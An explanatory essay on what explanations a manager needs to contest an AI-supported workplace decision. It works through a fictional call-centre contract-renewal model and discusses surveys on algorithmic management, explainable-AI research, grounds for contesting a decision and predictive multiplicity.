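# What an explanation must contain for a manager to contest an AI-supported decision

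## AI-supported decisions at work and the manager's part in them

An AI-supported decision at work is a decision about a worker for which software supplies a score, ranking, recommendation or text, and for which a person is formally responsible. Some employers use such software to choose whom to interview. Others use it to manage existing staff, a practice called algorithmic management. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, by the labour-law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), describes its growing use to assign tasks, set shifts, assess performance, influence pay and recommend disciplinary measures.

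The responsible person is usually a manager, which here means whoever in the employing organisation has to accept, change or reject the system's output. The decision concerns an affected worker, who may be an employee, an applicant or someone who finds work through a platform. The EU's AI Act adds the roles of provider, which supplies the system, and deployer, which uses it. In most of what follows, the deployer is the employer.

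Making a manager formally responsible for a decision achieves little if the manager cannot tell when the AI's output is wrong. A number alone gives the manager almost nothing to check. An explanation with the right contents would let the manager find an error, give reasons for disagreeing and get the decision changed, but it is difficult to work out what those contents are.

An AI system often gives the manager a score, such as an estimated probability or a number of points. It may instead give a ranking, in which a worker can drop several places because colleagues improved or new applicants came in, even though nothing about that worker changed. A flag reduces a score to a yes or a no, so a manager who sees only the flag cannot tell a borderline case from a clear one. Some systems also use a language model (software that generates prose) to draft text, such as a paragraph for an appraisal.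 Such a paragraph can read like a colleague's considered opinion even if the system did nothing comparable to considering the case.

### One decision, from the record to the letter

A team leader at a fictional call centre must decide whether to renew an agent's fixed-term contract, and the software recommends against it. All the numbers in this example are also fictional.

The process began with the employer's record of the agent's handling time per call (9.4 minutes), absences (11 days) and call quality score (82 points). Each of these items is a feature, meaning one piece of information that a model uses as input.

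A model then turns the features into an estimate. This one is a logistic regression, about the simplest kind of statistical model that produces a probability. It first adds the features up, each with its own weight:

z = 0.32 + 0.4 × handling minutes + 0.07 × absence days − 0.05 × quality score

The sum z can be any number, positive or negative, so a second formula squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

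p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The estimated probability of low performance, p, rises with longer calls and more absence and falls with better quality. Each extra minute per call multiplies the odds of low performance, p/(1 − p), by about 1.5, and each extra day of absence multiplies them by about 1.07. For this agent, z = 0.32 + 3.76 + 0.77 − 4.10 = 0.75, which gives p = 0.68.

If the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match long-run outcomes, about 68 of every hundred agents who score 0.68 will turn out to be low performers. The team leader wants to know whether this agent is among those 68 or the other 32, and cannot learn that from the score. The meaning of "low performance" also depends on how somebody labelled the past cases from which the model learned its weights. If the labels were supervisors' past ratings, p is the probability of a poor rating rather than of poor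 performance.

The call centre's system then applies a threshold: it recommends against renewal whenever p is above 0.60, and this agent's p is 0.68. The two formulas don't determine that threshold. Someone at the provider or the employer chose it, presumably by considering how many agents the company was willing to lose by mistake and how many weak ones it was willing to keep. With a threshold of 0.70, the same model would give the opposite recommendation for the same agent with the same record.

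The recommendation is the result of that comparison put into words. "Do not renew" looks the same on the screen for an agent at 0.61 and an agent at 0.99. The team leader who receives it may know much that is not among the three features, such as how the agent sounds on a difficult call or who has been covering for whom. The team leader accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation, and the employer sends the agent a letter. The agent may not find out that software played a part unless someone chooses or is required to mention it.

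There are two problems behind this agent's record that the three numbers don't show, and a team leader who redoes the arithmetic will find it correct. The problems themselves matter less here than what a manager would have to see to discover them.

### Signing off, reviewing, contesting

The call centre could have given the team leader a different part, or none. Under full automation, the software's output takes effect without anyone considering the case, so the system sends the letter when p passes 0.60. Under recommendation with sign-off, the arrangement in the example, nothing happens until a manager approves. Under review after an objection, a person looks at the case because the worker has complained about a decision that a person or the software has already made. An employer can combine these. It might automate the letter and promise a review to anyone who objects, or have the team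 leader sign off first and a more senior manager hear complaints.

A decision that a manager signs off can have the same result as a fully automated one, although the two are formally very different. A team leader with forty renewals to get through on a Friday afternoon, and no information beyond the recommendation, may approve all forty. The outcome for the agents is then the same as if the system had sent the letters itself. How much such a signature counts is also a legal question under both the GDPR (the EU's data-protection law) and the AI Act.

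Contesting, overriding and recourse are easily confused. Contesting a recommendation or decision means challenging it on stated grounds so that someone reviews, changes or withdraws it. Overriding means disregarding, changing or reversing the system's output. Recourse is advice on what a person could change to get a different decision in future, given on the assumption that the present decision is correct.

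A team leader who clicks "renew" on a hunch has overridden the system without contesting it, and has no reason to give if head office asks for one. A team leader who lacks the authority to renew can still contest the decision by writing to whoever has that authority and naming the input or rule that is wrong. Telling the agent to keep calls shorter next time is recourse. It might be kind and useful advice, but it accepts the decision, and if the recorded handling time were wrong, the agent would be changing a habit because of an error. An explanation that works well for recourse can therefore be nearly useless for contesting, and designers who treat the two as one goal will probably serve the manager badly.

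A manager can contest a decision before or after it takes effect. Contesting it beforehand does little harm, because the team leader can hold back the letter and the agent keeps the job while someone looks into the team leader's question. But nobody has yet heard from the agent, who is often the person best placed to say that a figure is wrong. Afterwards, the manager has the agent's account, but the agent may already have lost wages or taken other work, and the manager may be reviewing a decision he or she signed. The timing slightly changes what the explanation has to contain. Before the decision takes effect, it has to alert the manager to a possible problem. Once the agent has made a specific complaint, the manager needs the means to check it.

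### How common these systems are

Survey estimates of the share of firms using algorithmic management range from about one in seven to nine in ten. Most of that variation arises because researchers counted different things and asked different people.

The most detailed employer survey comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports the results. Between June and August 2024, the polling company Ipsos telephoned 6,047 mid-level managers at firms with 20 or more employees in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The researchers stratified the sample by firm size and sector and weighted the answers to make them representative. They asked about fifteen specific uses of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers.

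The OECD's policy brief on the results, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, counts a firm as an adopter if it has software for at least one of the fifteen uses. By that measure, 90% of firms in the United States had adopted algorithmic management, as had 79% on average in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. The definition doesn't require AI, and it includes software that collects data about workers without processing it. Monitoring working time is one of the fifteen uses, so a firm with only a digital time clock would seem to qualify.

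The figures for evaluation tools are closer to the call-centre case, and they are much lower outside the United States. They average 35% in the European countries, ranging from 27% in Italy to 40% in France, and fall to 11% in Japan. American firms reported around 90% for every type of tool. Across all six countries, 14% of firms used software to sanction poor performance and 23% used it to reward good performance. The survey's list of fifteen uses does not include hiring or dismissal, so the survey does not show how often software recommends either.

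The European Commission published a newer survey, a Flash Eurobarometer, on 14 October 2026. It covers small and medium-sized companies and somewhat larger "mid-caps". According to EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026), 42% of these companies already use AI or algorithmic management and another 21% plan to. The definition includes both tools that automate decisions and tools that make recommendations but leave the final decision to people.

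The survey also put performance monitoring at 36%, staff scheduling and logistics at 30%, and customer service at 47%, but press reports differ on what these are percentages of. EUbusiness gives the 36% as a share of the enterprises interviewed. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) gives all three as shares of the companies that use the tools. The second reading must be right, since only 42% of all companies use the tools at all, so 47% cannot be using them for customer service. Performance monitoring therefore comes to roughly 15% of all the companies surveyed (36% of 42%).

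The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), cites the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, which used a large probability sample from 35 countries, as finding that algorithmic management affects 42.3% of EU workers, with 27% in Greece and 70% in Denmark. But in Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026), which draws on the same data, a worker counts if a computer program does the task in question even "to some extent". EPRS also cites an earlier Eurobarometer figure of 51.3% and a 2024 survey of enterprises about workplace risks, in which only 14.5% of firms used algorithmic management. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a few large employers can cover many workers and the surveys word their questions differently. Software that watches or schedules people seems to be ordinary in European workplaces, while software that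 judges them seems to be a minority practice, though not a rare one.

EUbusiness reports that in the Eurobarometer, 90% of companies say people take the decisions and only 2% of decisions are fully automated, while 61% of companies say AI helps them decide. EPRS likewise finds that most current tools assist managers rather than replace them. Sign-off by a manager, or something like it, is therefore the normal arrangement, and the manager's part matters more than the debate about fully automated firing might suggest. However, the 90% figure doesn't show how people made the decisions, and it would include a team leader who approved forty recommendations in one afternoon. The survey also found that 49% of companies do not trust AI or automated systems for decisions about staff. This is compatible with widespread use because many companies that use the tools have applied them only to customers.

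The OECD survey covers the manager's own position most directly. Among managers whose firms use the tools, 60% said that the tools improve the quality of their decisions, which they attributed to more information, speed and autonomy. Yet nearly two-thirds of the same group reported at least one problem. The most common was unclear accountability when a decision turns out wrong (28%), followed by an inability to follow the logic of the system's decisions or recommendations (27%).

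The 27% are managers who reported a problem, and nobody tested whether the other 73% could explain a recommendation if asked. The true share who could not is quite possibly higher, because managers who have never tried to challenge a score have had little occasion to notice that it is opaque. The share who have the problem themselves could also be lower, because the question covered problems managers had observed in their workplace, and some may have had colleagues in mind. The two leading complaints can affect the same person, since a team leader who cannot say where 0.68 came from must also sign the letter without being sure who is accountable if the number is wrong.

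## What developers, managers and affected workers each need explained

How much an explanation helps depends on what the recipient has to do next. Many managers in the OECD survey reported trouble following a system's logic, but understanding it would not always help them decide. The call centre's model is a line of arithmetic, and a team leader who understands it fully may still not know whether to dismiss a particular agent.

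The engineer who maintains the model needs to know how it behaves across many cases and how to repair it. The team leader has to decide whether to follow this recommendation. The agent wants to know what the company held against them and how to answer it. A works council (an elected body representing a company's employees, common in Germany and some neighbouring countries) or a regulator asks whether the company should be using such a system for renewals at all.

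| Audience | Content | Scope | Timing | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Error rates, weights of the features, inputs on which the model fails, changes in incoming data | Whole model, with single cases as samples | Before release, then continuously | The developer finds the fault, and the repaired model makes fewer errors |
| Manager | The recorded inputs and their origin, how each one counted, the threshold, what the system leaves out | One case, plus the model's known weaknesses | An overview before first use, the rest before signing | The manager follows sound recommendations and rejects faulty ones for reasons that others can check |
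| Affected worker | The facts and rules the employer relied on, who decided, how to reply | One case | While the employer can still change the decision | The worker can correct an error or answer a specific point |
| Works council or regulator | Purpose, justification, error rates for different groups, safeguards | Whole system, including the people and procedures around the model | Before introduction, then at intervals | The body can approve, restrict or stop the system on evidence |

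A manager needs explanations of both the individual case and the model as a whole. The team leader is deciding about one agent, but judging that agent's score takes some knowledge of the whole model, such as which kinds of agent it tends to score wrongly. The team leader needs that knowledge before the renewals begin. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a review for the construction industry, likewise suggests that a construction manager with a risk-assessment tool would want an overview of it during onboarding.

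IEEE P7001, an engineering standard on transparency, groups people differently. According to *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025), its groups are end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The team leader is clearly an end user, but the agent doesn't fit comfortably into any of the five groups.

### What each audience is trying to achieve

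Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) argued in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* that different communities want explanations for different purposes, and complained that the literature barely represented users. The fullest list of purposes is in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* by Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), who searched more than 100 publications and collected 29 aims, divided among users (such as hiring managers), developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. In their account, an explanation succeeds if it gives people the understanding they need to meet their aim. They also distinguish between knowing whether a system is fair and the system being fair. For example, a team leader may learn from a good explanation that a recommendation is unfair, but the agent will still lose the job unless somebody acts on it.

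Contesting a decision is not among the 29 aims. The closest are finding and fixing errors and verifying that the system does what it should, both of which Langer and colleagues assign to developers. They assign users aims such as trust, usability and autonomy, though they warn that users who trust a system too much will accept outputs they should challenge. Where a publication named no audience, the researchers chose one themselves, mostly by common sense, so the list is better evidence of the field's habits than of what managers need. Most of the publications also reported no empirical investigation, including 23 of the 25 listed under accountability.

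Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) focus on contesting in *Two Means to an End Goal*. They interviewed 14 experts in the regulation and design of AI, recruited from European universities and public institutions. The experts were given 40 cards that named ways of explaining or contesting a decision, and each sorted them into groups of their own. They then discussed an algorithm that the French family-benefits agency uses to detect welfare fraud, taking the roles of both a fictional claimant it had flagged and the agency, and explored a map of the academic literature. The experts often put the explanation cards in a single pile but spread the contesting cards across piles such as appeals, rectification, auditing and court remedies.

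The researchers used these interviews to distinguish descriptive explanation, which covers how a system works, from normative explanation, which covers why anyone is justified in using it and following its recommendations. People need both kinds to judge whether one decision is acceptable and whether an organisation should have deployed the system. The agent will mostly care about the decision and the works council about the deployment. If the 0.60 threshold is bad policy, forty agents who each contest their own score will be disputing numbers that are correct under that policy, and a collective challenge to the threshold would serve them better. Schmude and colleagues studied public agencies and recruited experts rather than claimants or caseworkers, so their distinctions apply to workplaces only by analogy, though the analogy seems close.

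### Explanations that stayed with the engineers

Companies used to give explanations mainly to the people who built the models. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about fifty people from some thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools. They wanted these tools mostly for engineering: learning why a model did badly on certain inputs, dropping useless features, noticing when incoming data drifted from the training data, and getting a model through internal audit.

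The other thirty or so described how organisations had used explanations in practice, and engineers were the main audience there too. Of the eight deployments the researchers tabulated, five served engineers. The other three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators, whose position is similar to the team leader's. Even for these users, the organisations judged an explanation by its completeness, which is roughly whether the features' contributions add up to the model's output. The table lists no test of whether explanations improved loan officers' decisions. At one firm that explains credit models, decision-makers vetted the outputs and chose whether to override them before the firm generated the explanations, so the explanations came too late to help them contest a recommendation.

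The interviewees had sensible reasons for keeping the tools in-house. Explanations often contradicted what domain experts believed, sometimes because the model had picked up a spurious correlation. Some took too long to compute, and others risked exposing private data. One insurer wanted to show customers which past drivers had most influenced their premiums, but many of the drivers the method identified were outliers who influenced every customer's prediction. That result might be useful to an engineer looking for unusual data, but a customer would learn nothing from it. The sample may exaggerate the pattern a little, since this second group consisted of executives, researchers, engineers and professors, and included no loan officers.

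These interviews are now about seven years old, and researchers have since paid more attention to users. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (2021), for example, lists questions for builders to ask each audience, including whether people want insight into the system or into one case and what they mean to do with it. Employers have also put software's judgements in front of many more managers, and language models can now turn any chart into fluent sentences. But the problem of translating outputs for non-specialists may still be unsolved. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study with engineers of news recommendation systems, cites findings that practitioners struggle to turn a model's outputs into explanations that mean something to people. It also cites evidence that data scientists over-trust and misuse explainability tools. Managers will presumably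 do no better with charts that specialists misread.

### The engineer's chart on the team leader's screen

Suppose the call centre copies the engineer's chart onto the team leader's screen. Each bar is a feature attribution, a number for how much one feature moved this agent's output compared with the average agent's. Say the average agent takes 6.9 minutes per call, has 6 days of absence and scores 85 for quality. This agent's extra 2.5 minutes per call add 1.00 to z, the 5 extra days of absence add 0.35, and the quality score, which is 3 points lower, adds 0.15. Together they raise z from −0.75 to 0.75 and the estimated probability of low performance from 0.32 to 0.68.

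The credit-model firm in the interviews could turn such bars into percentages. Bhatt and colleagues give the example "55% of the decision was decided by your age". In the same format, the team leader would read "67% of the decision was decided by handling time" (1.00 out of 1.50).

The sentence is misleading even though its arithmetic is right. The 67% is a share of the gap between this agent and the average one, so it would change with a different comparison group. It is not a share of the decision, because the team leader has not made one yet and the chart leaves out the threshold. The sentence also implies that long calls cause poor performance, when the model has learned only that agents with long calls tended to have the "low performance" label in the past. The bar would look just as convincing if the recorded 9.4 minutes were wrong.

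The engineer avoids most of these mistakes because she has more information. With a thousand charts, she may notice that handling time dominates for every agent at one site, suspect a faulty timer and have someone fix it. The team leader has one chart, nothing to compare it with and no power to change the model. He or she may well glance at the longest bar, decide that call length is a fair measure, and sign.

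### Reasons that a manager can weigh

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue that a person who answers for a decision needs to know more than what caused an output. They start from a standard condition in moral philosophy, that people are responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing under the relevant description. In their example, a human-resources manager called Herbert rejects a Black applicant, April, because his biased hiring software recommended it. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but without an explanation he is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her. He is therefore not responsible for the discrimination, and quite possibly nobody else is either.

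Now suppose that Herbert disagrees with the software. He has put April in his top three for good but inconclusive reasons, such as her grades and her work abroad, and the system leaves her out. The system may have a bug or a bias, or it may have detected a pattern that he missed, perhaps that people with her combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so whatever he does is arbitrary. Baum and colleagues conclude that an unexplained recommendation is pointless when it matches the manager's view and undermines his responsibility when it doesn't.

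The argument is slightly too strong. Agreement can be useful, since a second opinion can reasonably make someone more confident. Herbert could also follow whichever of the two has been right more often. The philosophers concede this in a note, but reply that the two records may be equally good and that it is hard to measure success at picking the best applicant. Their reply applies well to the call centre, which never finds out how the agents it let go would have performed.

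To settle the disagreement, Herbert has to know what it is about. It may be a disagreement of fact, as when a team leader believes that the agent missed 8 days but the record shows 11. It may also be a disagreement of relation, in which the facts are agreed but the team leader counts them differently from the system. For example, a team leader might accept the 9.4 minutes but see long calls as a sign of patience. The explanation therefore has to contain the facts that the system relied on, whether each one counted for or against the person or cancelled out another, and how strongly. A bar of +0.35 for absence covers only part of this. It shows a cause of the output, but the team leader cannot weigh absence as a reason without knowing why it should count against renewing this agent.

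A counterfactual explanation, which states what different inputs would have changed the output, can leave the same gap. In another version of the example, April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university, and Herbert learns that the system would have recommended her without the bribe. He still can't tell whether the system took the bribe as evidence against April's character or merely stopped counting the degree in her favour. He might accept one of these reasons and reject the other.

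Baum and colleagues use "reasons" to mean only information that played a certain part in producing a system's output. *The Reasons of AI Systems*, by Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, defends this usage against four objections. Finding the reasons in a realistic system is a more serious difficulty. For a model with thousands of parameters, they might have to come from a simpler model that imitates the original near the case in question, and the imitation may be wrong. Baum and colleagues admit that their own example system is unrealistically simple, and they leave open how many reasons to show and how to choose them.

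### Questioning the tool during the work

A manager can do little with a list of reasons, even a good one, except read it. Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan (2020), in *Shaping Our Tools*, argue that professionals need tools they can question and correct while they work. One of their cases is predictive coding, software that lawyers use to search documents during litigation. They criticize policy debates for treating explanations as static and challenges as a separate procedure, such as an appeal. A contestable tool would let professionals see the training data, inputs and decision rules, change an input to see how the prediction changes, and record disagreements that help improve the model. Professionals would also set the thresholds themselves, and the thresholds would stay visible.

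A visible threshold would let the team leader see that this is a fairly close call. Recorded disagreements would also help the engineer, who needs many cases to find a fault. But lawyers have professional duties that they can cite against an employer, while the team leader works for a company that may itself have chosen the 0.60 threshold. If all team leaders set their own thresholds, two agents with identical records could get different letters because they were on different teams. It seems safer to let managers see and challenge the threshold than to let each of them change it. Kluttz and colleagues call contestable design a research agenda and note that the evidence on whether explanations lead to correct decisions is inconclusive.

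### The comparison with human decisions

Managers dismissed people long before software recommended it, and they seldom explained their decisions in this much detail. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society about research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, similarly reports that we wrongly believe we understand how other people decide.

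In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters (2022) recounts an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked them to justify their choice. Most did not notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

Peters nevertheless denies that people and software are always equally opaque, because people who give a reason often hold themselves to it afterwards. A supervisor who says he dismissed someone for absences will find it awkward to keep a colleague with the same absences. An explanation that a program generates for a black-box model does not constrain the model's later decisions in this way. This argument is weaker for the call centre's model, a fixed formula that applies the same weights to every agent more consistently than any supervisor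 would.

The double-standard objection counts against part of what Baum and colleagues ask for. They want explanations to report only information that contributed to the output, with nothing made up, and the people in the photograph experiment could not have met that standard. But Baum and colleagues also accept that human reasons simplify a far more complex process, and they ask software for the kind of reasons that experts already give each other. The objection applies less to the case for contestable tools, because a team leader can already ask a colleague follow-up questions about a recommendation, and a contestable tool would allow the same with software. Access to training data has no close human equivalent; the nearest is asking how many agents the colleague has supervised.

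The objection is strongest against a demand for a complete account of causes, which a manager does not need. UK public law has a more useful standard for human reasons. In a summary of a judgment by Lady Simler, the barristers' chambers 11KBW explains that what fairness requires often depends on whether people can effectively use their right to challenge the decision, and that no single threshold applies to every case. This standard covers public authorities, not private employers, but it suits the call centre. Neither a supervisor's "not a good fit" nor "67% handling time" would meet it. The standard is also a fair test of the team leader's own reasons for overriding the software, which may be no more reliable than the reasons people gave for the wrong photograph.

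## Grounds for overturning a decision and the evidence each one needs

A team leader who disagrees with the software needs a ground and evidence for it. A ground is a kind of fault that would justify changing the decision, and the evidence must show that this case has that fault. A feeling that the score is too high is neither a ground nor evidence. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) works out what evidence should be enough, by the decision-maker's own standards, to reverse a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes a lower standard for the evidence needed to start a review.

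Both papers concern the person affected by the decision, such as a rejected loan applicant. Huang and Grote also assume that the software decides alone and explicitly exclude cases in which a human makes the final decision. Most of the reasoning also applies to a manager, but a manager has different information and usually contests a recommendation before anyone has acted on it.

### Three versions of one decision

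Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish three decisions about the same person. In the call centre's terms, they are:

- The normatively correct decision: do not renew if the agent would really turn out to be a low performer.
- The epistemically correct decision: do not renew if the true probability of low performance, given the agent's true features, is above the threshold.
- The actual decision: do not renew if the model's estimate of that probability, given the recorded features, is above the threshold.

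"Normatively" refers to the employer's own norm, which here is to keep agents who perform well and let the others go. Freiesleben and colleagues do not ask whether that norm is good. Nobody can observe the normatively correct decision when the contract comes up for renewal, so the employer must rely on probabilities and accept some mistakes. Even with a perfect record and a perfect model, 32 of every hundred agents who score 0.68 would be good agents who lose their contracts. Those decisions would be epistemically correct but normatively wrong.

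The actual decision can differ from the epistemically correct one because a recorded value or the model's estimate is wrong. The table lists the four resulting levels of contestability, from the strongest ground to the weakest.

| Level | What someone has to show | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | The decision is wrong about this agent | Overlooked facts, the nearest substitute for knowing the outcome |
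| Epistemic | The decision is wrong given this agent's true features | Wrong input values, or disagreement among equally accurate models |
| "Somewhere contestable" | The system makes a wrong decision for some similar set of features | A clash between certain explanations and a sound rule of thumb |
| "Somewhere inaccurate" | The model's estimate is off for some similar set of features | A clash of the same kind, with weaker implications |

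Only the top two levels are about this agent. Nearly every model has errors somewhere, so finding an error among similar agents justifies a closer look but not a reversal of the recommendation. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that standard explanation methods reach only the two lower levels.

If the record is correct, an epistemically wrong decision implies that the model's estimate is wrong too. But a false record can lead to a wrong decision even when the model is flawless. If someone gives the model the wrong number of absences, it will recommend against the wrong agent, and studying the model would not reveal the mistake.

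### A wrong value in the record

Eight of the agent's 11 days of absence are recording errors. With the correct figure of 3 days, z falls by 8 × 0.07 = 0.56, from 0.75 to 0.19, and p falls from 0.68 to 0.55. Because p is now below the threshold of 0.60, the recommendation changes to renewal.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an error like this makes a decision epistemically contestable under three conditions: the person can prove the true values, those values reverse the model's output, and the model gives the epistemically correct decision whenever its inputs are correct. Hardly any real model meets the third condition, but the employer can't easily raise that objection, because it would have to say that it trusts the model's output for 11 days of absence but not for 3.

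Some errors are too small to change the recommendation. If only four of the 11 days were wrong, p would still be 0.62 and the recommendation would stand; it takes five to bring p just under 0.60. A team leader who finds an error therefore needs to be able to enter the corrected value and see whether the recommendation changes. Freiesleben and colleagues call this what-if access and propose giving it to the affected person for a limited number of relevant inputs.

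In practice, errors usually go uncorrected because nobody notices them. Huang and Grote give the example of Aisha, a mortgage applicant whom a bank's system rejects because of her debt-to-income ratio. The figure might be out of date, someone might have mistyped it, or the formula might be wrong. They conclude that the easiest way to catch such mistakes is to show people their records and ask whether the records are correct. At the call centre, this would mean showing the agent the 11 days before the team leader signs anything.

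A systematic error is harder to remedy. If the timekeeping system has overcounted everyone's absences for years, the model learned its weights from inflated figures, so a true count of 3 days is not equivalent to a recorded count of 3 in the training data. Correcting one agent's record would also give that agent an advantage over colleagues whose records are still wrong. It would be better to correct all the records and retrain the model, but a team leader does not have the power to do that.

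### Equally accurate models that disagree

The call centre's model is one of many that the provider could have built from the same data. Developers choose a type of model, its settings and the sample of past cases, and some of these choices are arbitrary, such as the random number that starts the training. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but give different results for the same person. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and they call a collection of such models a Rashomon set.

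The theorem assumes correct inputs, so this calculation treats the original record as correct. Suppose the provider trains 20 equally accurate models, and 13 flag the agent while 7 do not. The 7 models (35%) are wrong if "do not renew" is the epistemically correct decision, and the 13 (65%) are wrong if "renew" is correct. At least 35% of the models are wrong about this agent in either case, so the estimated lower bound on the chance of error is 0.35, the smaller of the two shares.

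This number is the chance that a model drawn at random from the set is wrong about the agent, before anyone knows what that model recommends. The chance that this particular "do not renew" is wrong is a different number, because it also depends on how likely each answer was to begin with. The estimate is also rough. With only 20 models it could easily be off by 0.1, and Freiesleben and colleagues show that small samples tend to make it too low. The theorem also assumes that the employer has no good reason to prefer the model it uses. An employer that chose its model because it did best on the most recent agents could reply that it has such a reason.

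Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, call the same calculation the "conflict ratio", and their experiments show how a provider could underestimate it. They made artificial data in which half of the cases were undecidable. When they trained 10,000 models on a single sample, many of those cases appeared settled. With only 200 models, each trained on a different resample, they came close to the right answer. A provider that changes the settings but keeps the data fixed will therefore report too little disagreement, and a ratio of zero is only weak evidence that a case is settled.

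The ratio also depends on what counts as equally accurate. Frohnapfel and colleagues admitted any model within ten percentage points of the best one's accuracy, which is generous. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, used a margin of 1%. They built 78 alternative models with data from RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. Two models drawn at random agreed on 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. Most disagreements concerned people close to the threshold. If workplace models behave similarly, this ground will be unavailable to most agents.

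Evidence of predictive multiplicity, where it is available, does not show which decision to make. The bound would also be 0.35 for an agent whom 7 models flagged and 13 did not. If 0.35 were enough to reverse a decision, it would turn that agent's "renew" into "do not renew", against the majority of the models. Predictive multiplicity therefore does not seem sufficient for reversal, although Freiesleben and colleagues count it among the kinds of evidence that can be. Disagreement among the models is a good reason to stop relying on the recommendation, and the manager then needs some other basis for the decision.

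Singh and Castillo propose one such basis, which is to give each prisoner the lowest score any of the models produces. They call this a "built-in appeal" because people automatically get what a successful objection would have won them. Compared with their basic single models, the rule cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly classed as risky from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders it missed from 17% to 31%. They defend the rule by arguing that doubt should favour a person who faces punishment. Losing a job is also a serious harm, so an employer could reasonably adopt the rule. However, the employer would then have to renew an agent whom 19 of 20 models flagged.

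The other obvious basis is human judgement. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that deployers send high-conflict cases for human oversight. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical models, reports that deferring unstable cases to people eliminates the measurable disagreement. It also cites the philosophers Creel and Hellman, who argue that an isolated arbitrary decision is wrong only if some other right requires consistency. On that view, the agent has no complaint merely because a different random number would have saved the contract.

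The disagreement need not be permanent, because *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) presents a way to remove it. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) explains that the procedure finds a group of people about whom two models disagree and corrects one of the models so that it is right about the group on average. It repeats this until the models largely agree, and each correction can only improve accuracy. A provider could therefore use the procedure to answer an objection based on the 7 dissenting models. But the corrections stop once the models agree, which may be well before their predictions are accurate, so the agent could lose this ground for contesting the decision and still have a wrong score.

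### A fact the model never had

The agent handles complex complaints, where calls average 9.6 minutes. The recorded 9.4 minutes is correct and slightly below that average. But the model has no feature for call type, so 9.4 minutes raises the score as much as it would for an agent who only resets passwords.

Freiesleben and colleagues call a fact "overruling evidence" if taking it into account would reverse the epistemically correct decision. They appeal to the principle of total evidence, under which beliefs should rest on all the available evidence. They prove that decisions made with such additional facts are, on average, normatively wrong no more often than decisions made without them. The proof assumes that the decision-maker knows the true probabilities in both situations.

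The proof counts all mistakes equally, which works only with a threshold of 0.50. Suppose that 200 agents each have a true probability of 0.62 of being a low performer. With the threshold at 0.60, the employer lets them all go and is wrong about 76. Now a new fact divides them into 100 agents at 0.55 and 100 at 0.69. The employer keeps the first group, of whom 55 turn out to be low performers, and lets the second group go, of whom 31 do not, so the total number of mistakes rises from 76 to 86.

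The new fact was still worth having, since the employer now wrongly lets go 31 agents instead of 76. A threshold of 0.60 makes sense only if losing a good agent is 1.5 times as bad as keeping a weak one (0.60/0.40). With that weighting, the total for both kinds of mistake falls from 114 to 101.5. The theorem therefore holds under the weighting that the threshold implies.

The bigger difficulty in practice is that nobody knows the probability for an agent with these features who also handles complaints. Replacing the 9.4 minutes with the average agent's 6.9 gives p = 0.44, but that figure is only an illustration because the model learned its weights from unadjusted times. The team leader therefore has to argue the case without a corrected probability.

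Complaint calls take longer, as the 9.6-minute average shows, and long calls account for two-thirds of the gap between this agent's z and the average agent's. The argument also requires that the quality score doesn't already make up for the difficulty of the work. If the people who mark calls are lenient about complaints, 82 points may overstate how well the agent performs. The best evidence would be how earlier complaint handlers with similar scores went on to perform. If most of them did well, the model is probably unfair to the whole complaints team.

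Huang and Grote describe a similar argument in medicine. A model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, because vegan diets often lack iron. But he has thalassemia, and people with that condition tend to have too much iron, so the pattern does not fit him. They note that he would need to know a lot about diet, anaemia and his own condition to argue this. The team leader is better placed, since knowing how complaint calls work is part of the job.

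Sometimes only the affected person knows a fact that the algorithm lacks. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) describes a real case in which a student told a college adviser about a medical condition that made it impossible to walk long distances. The advising algorithm had no information about the condition. The adviser arranged a timetable with classrooms close together, and the student got high grades.

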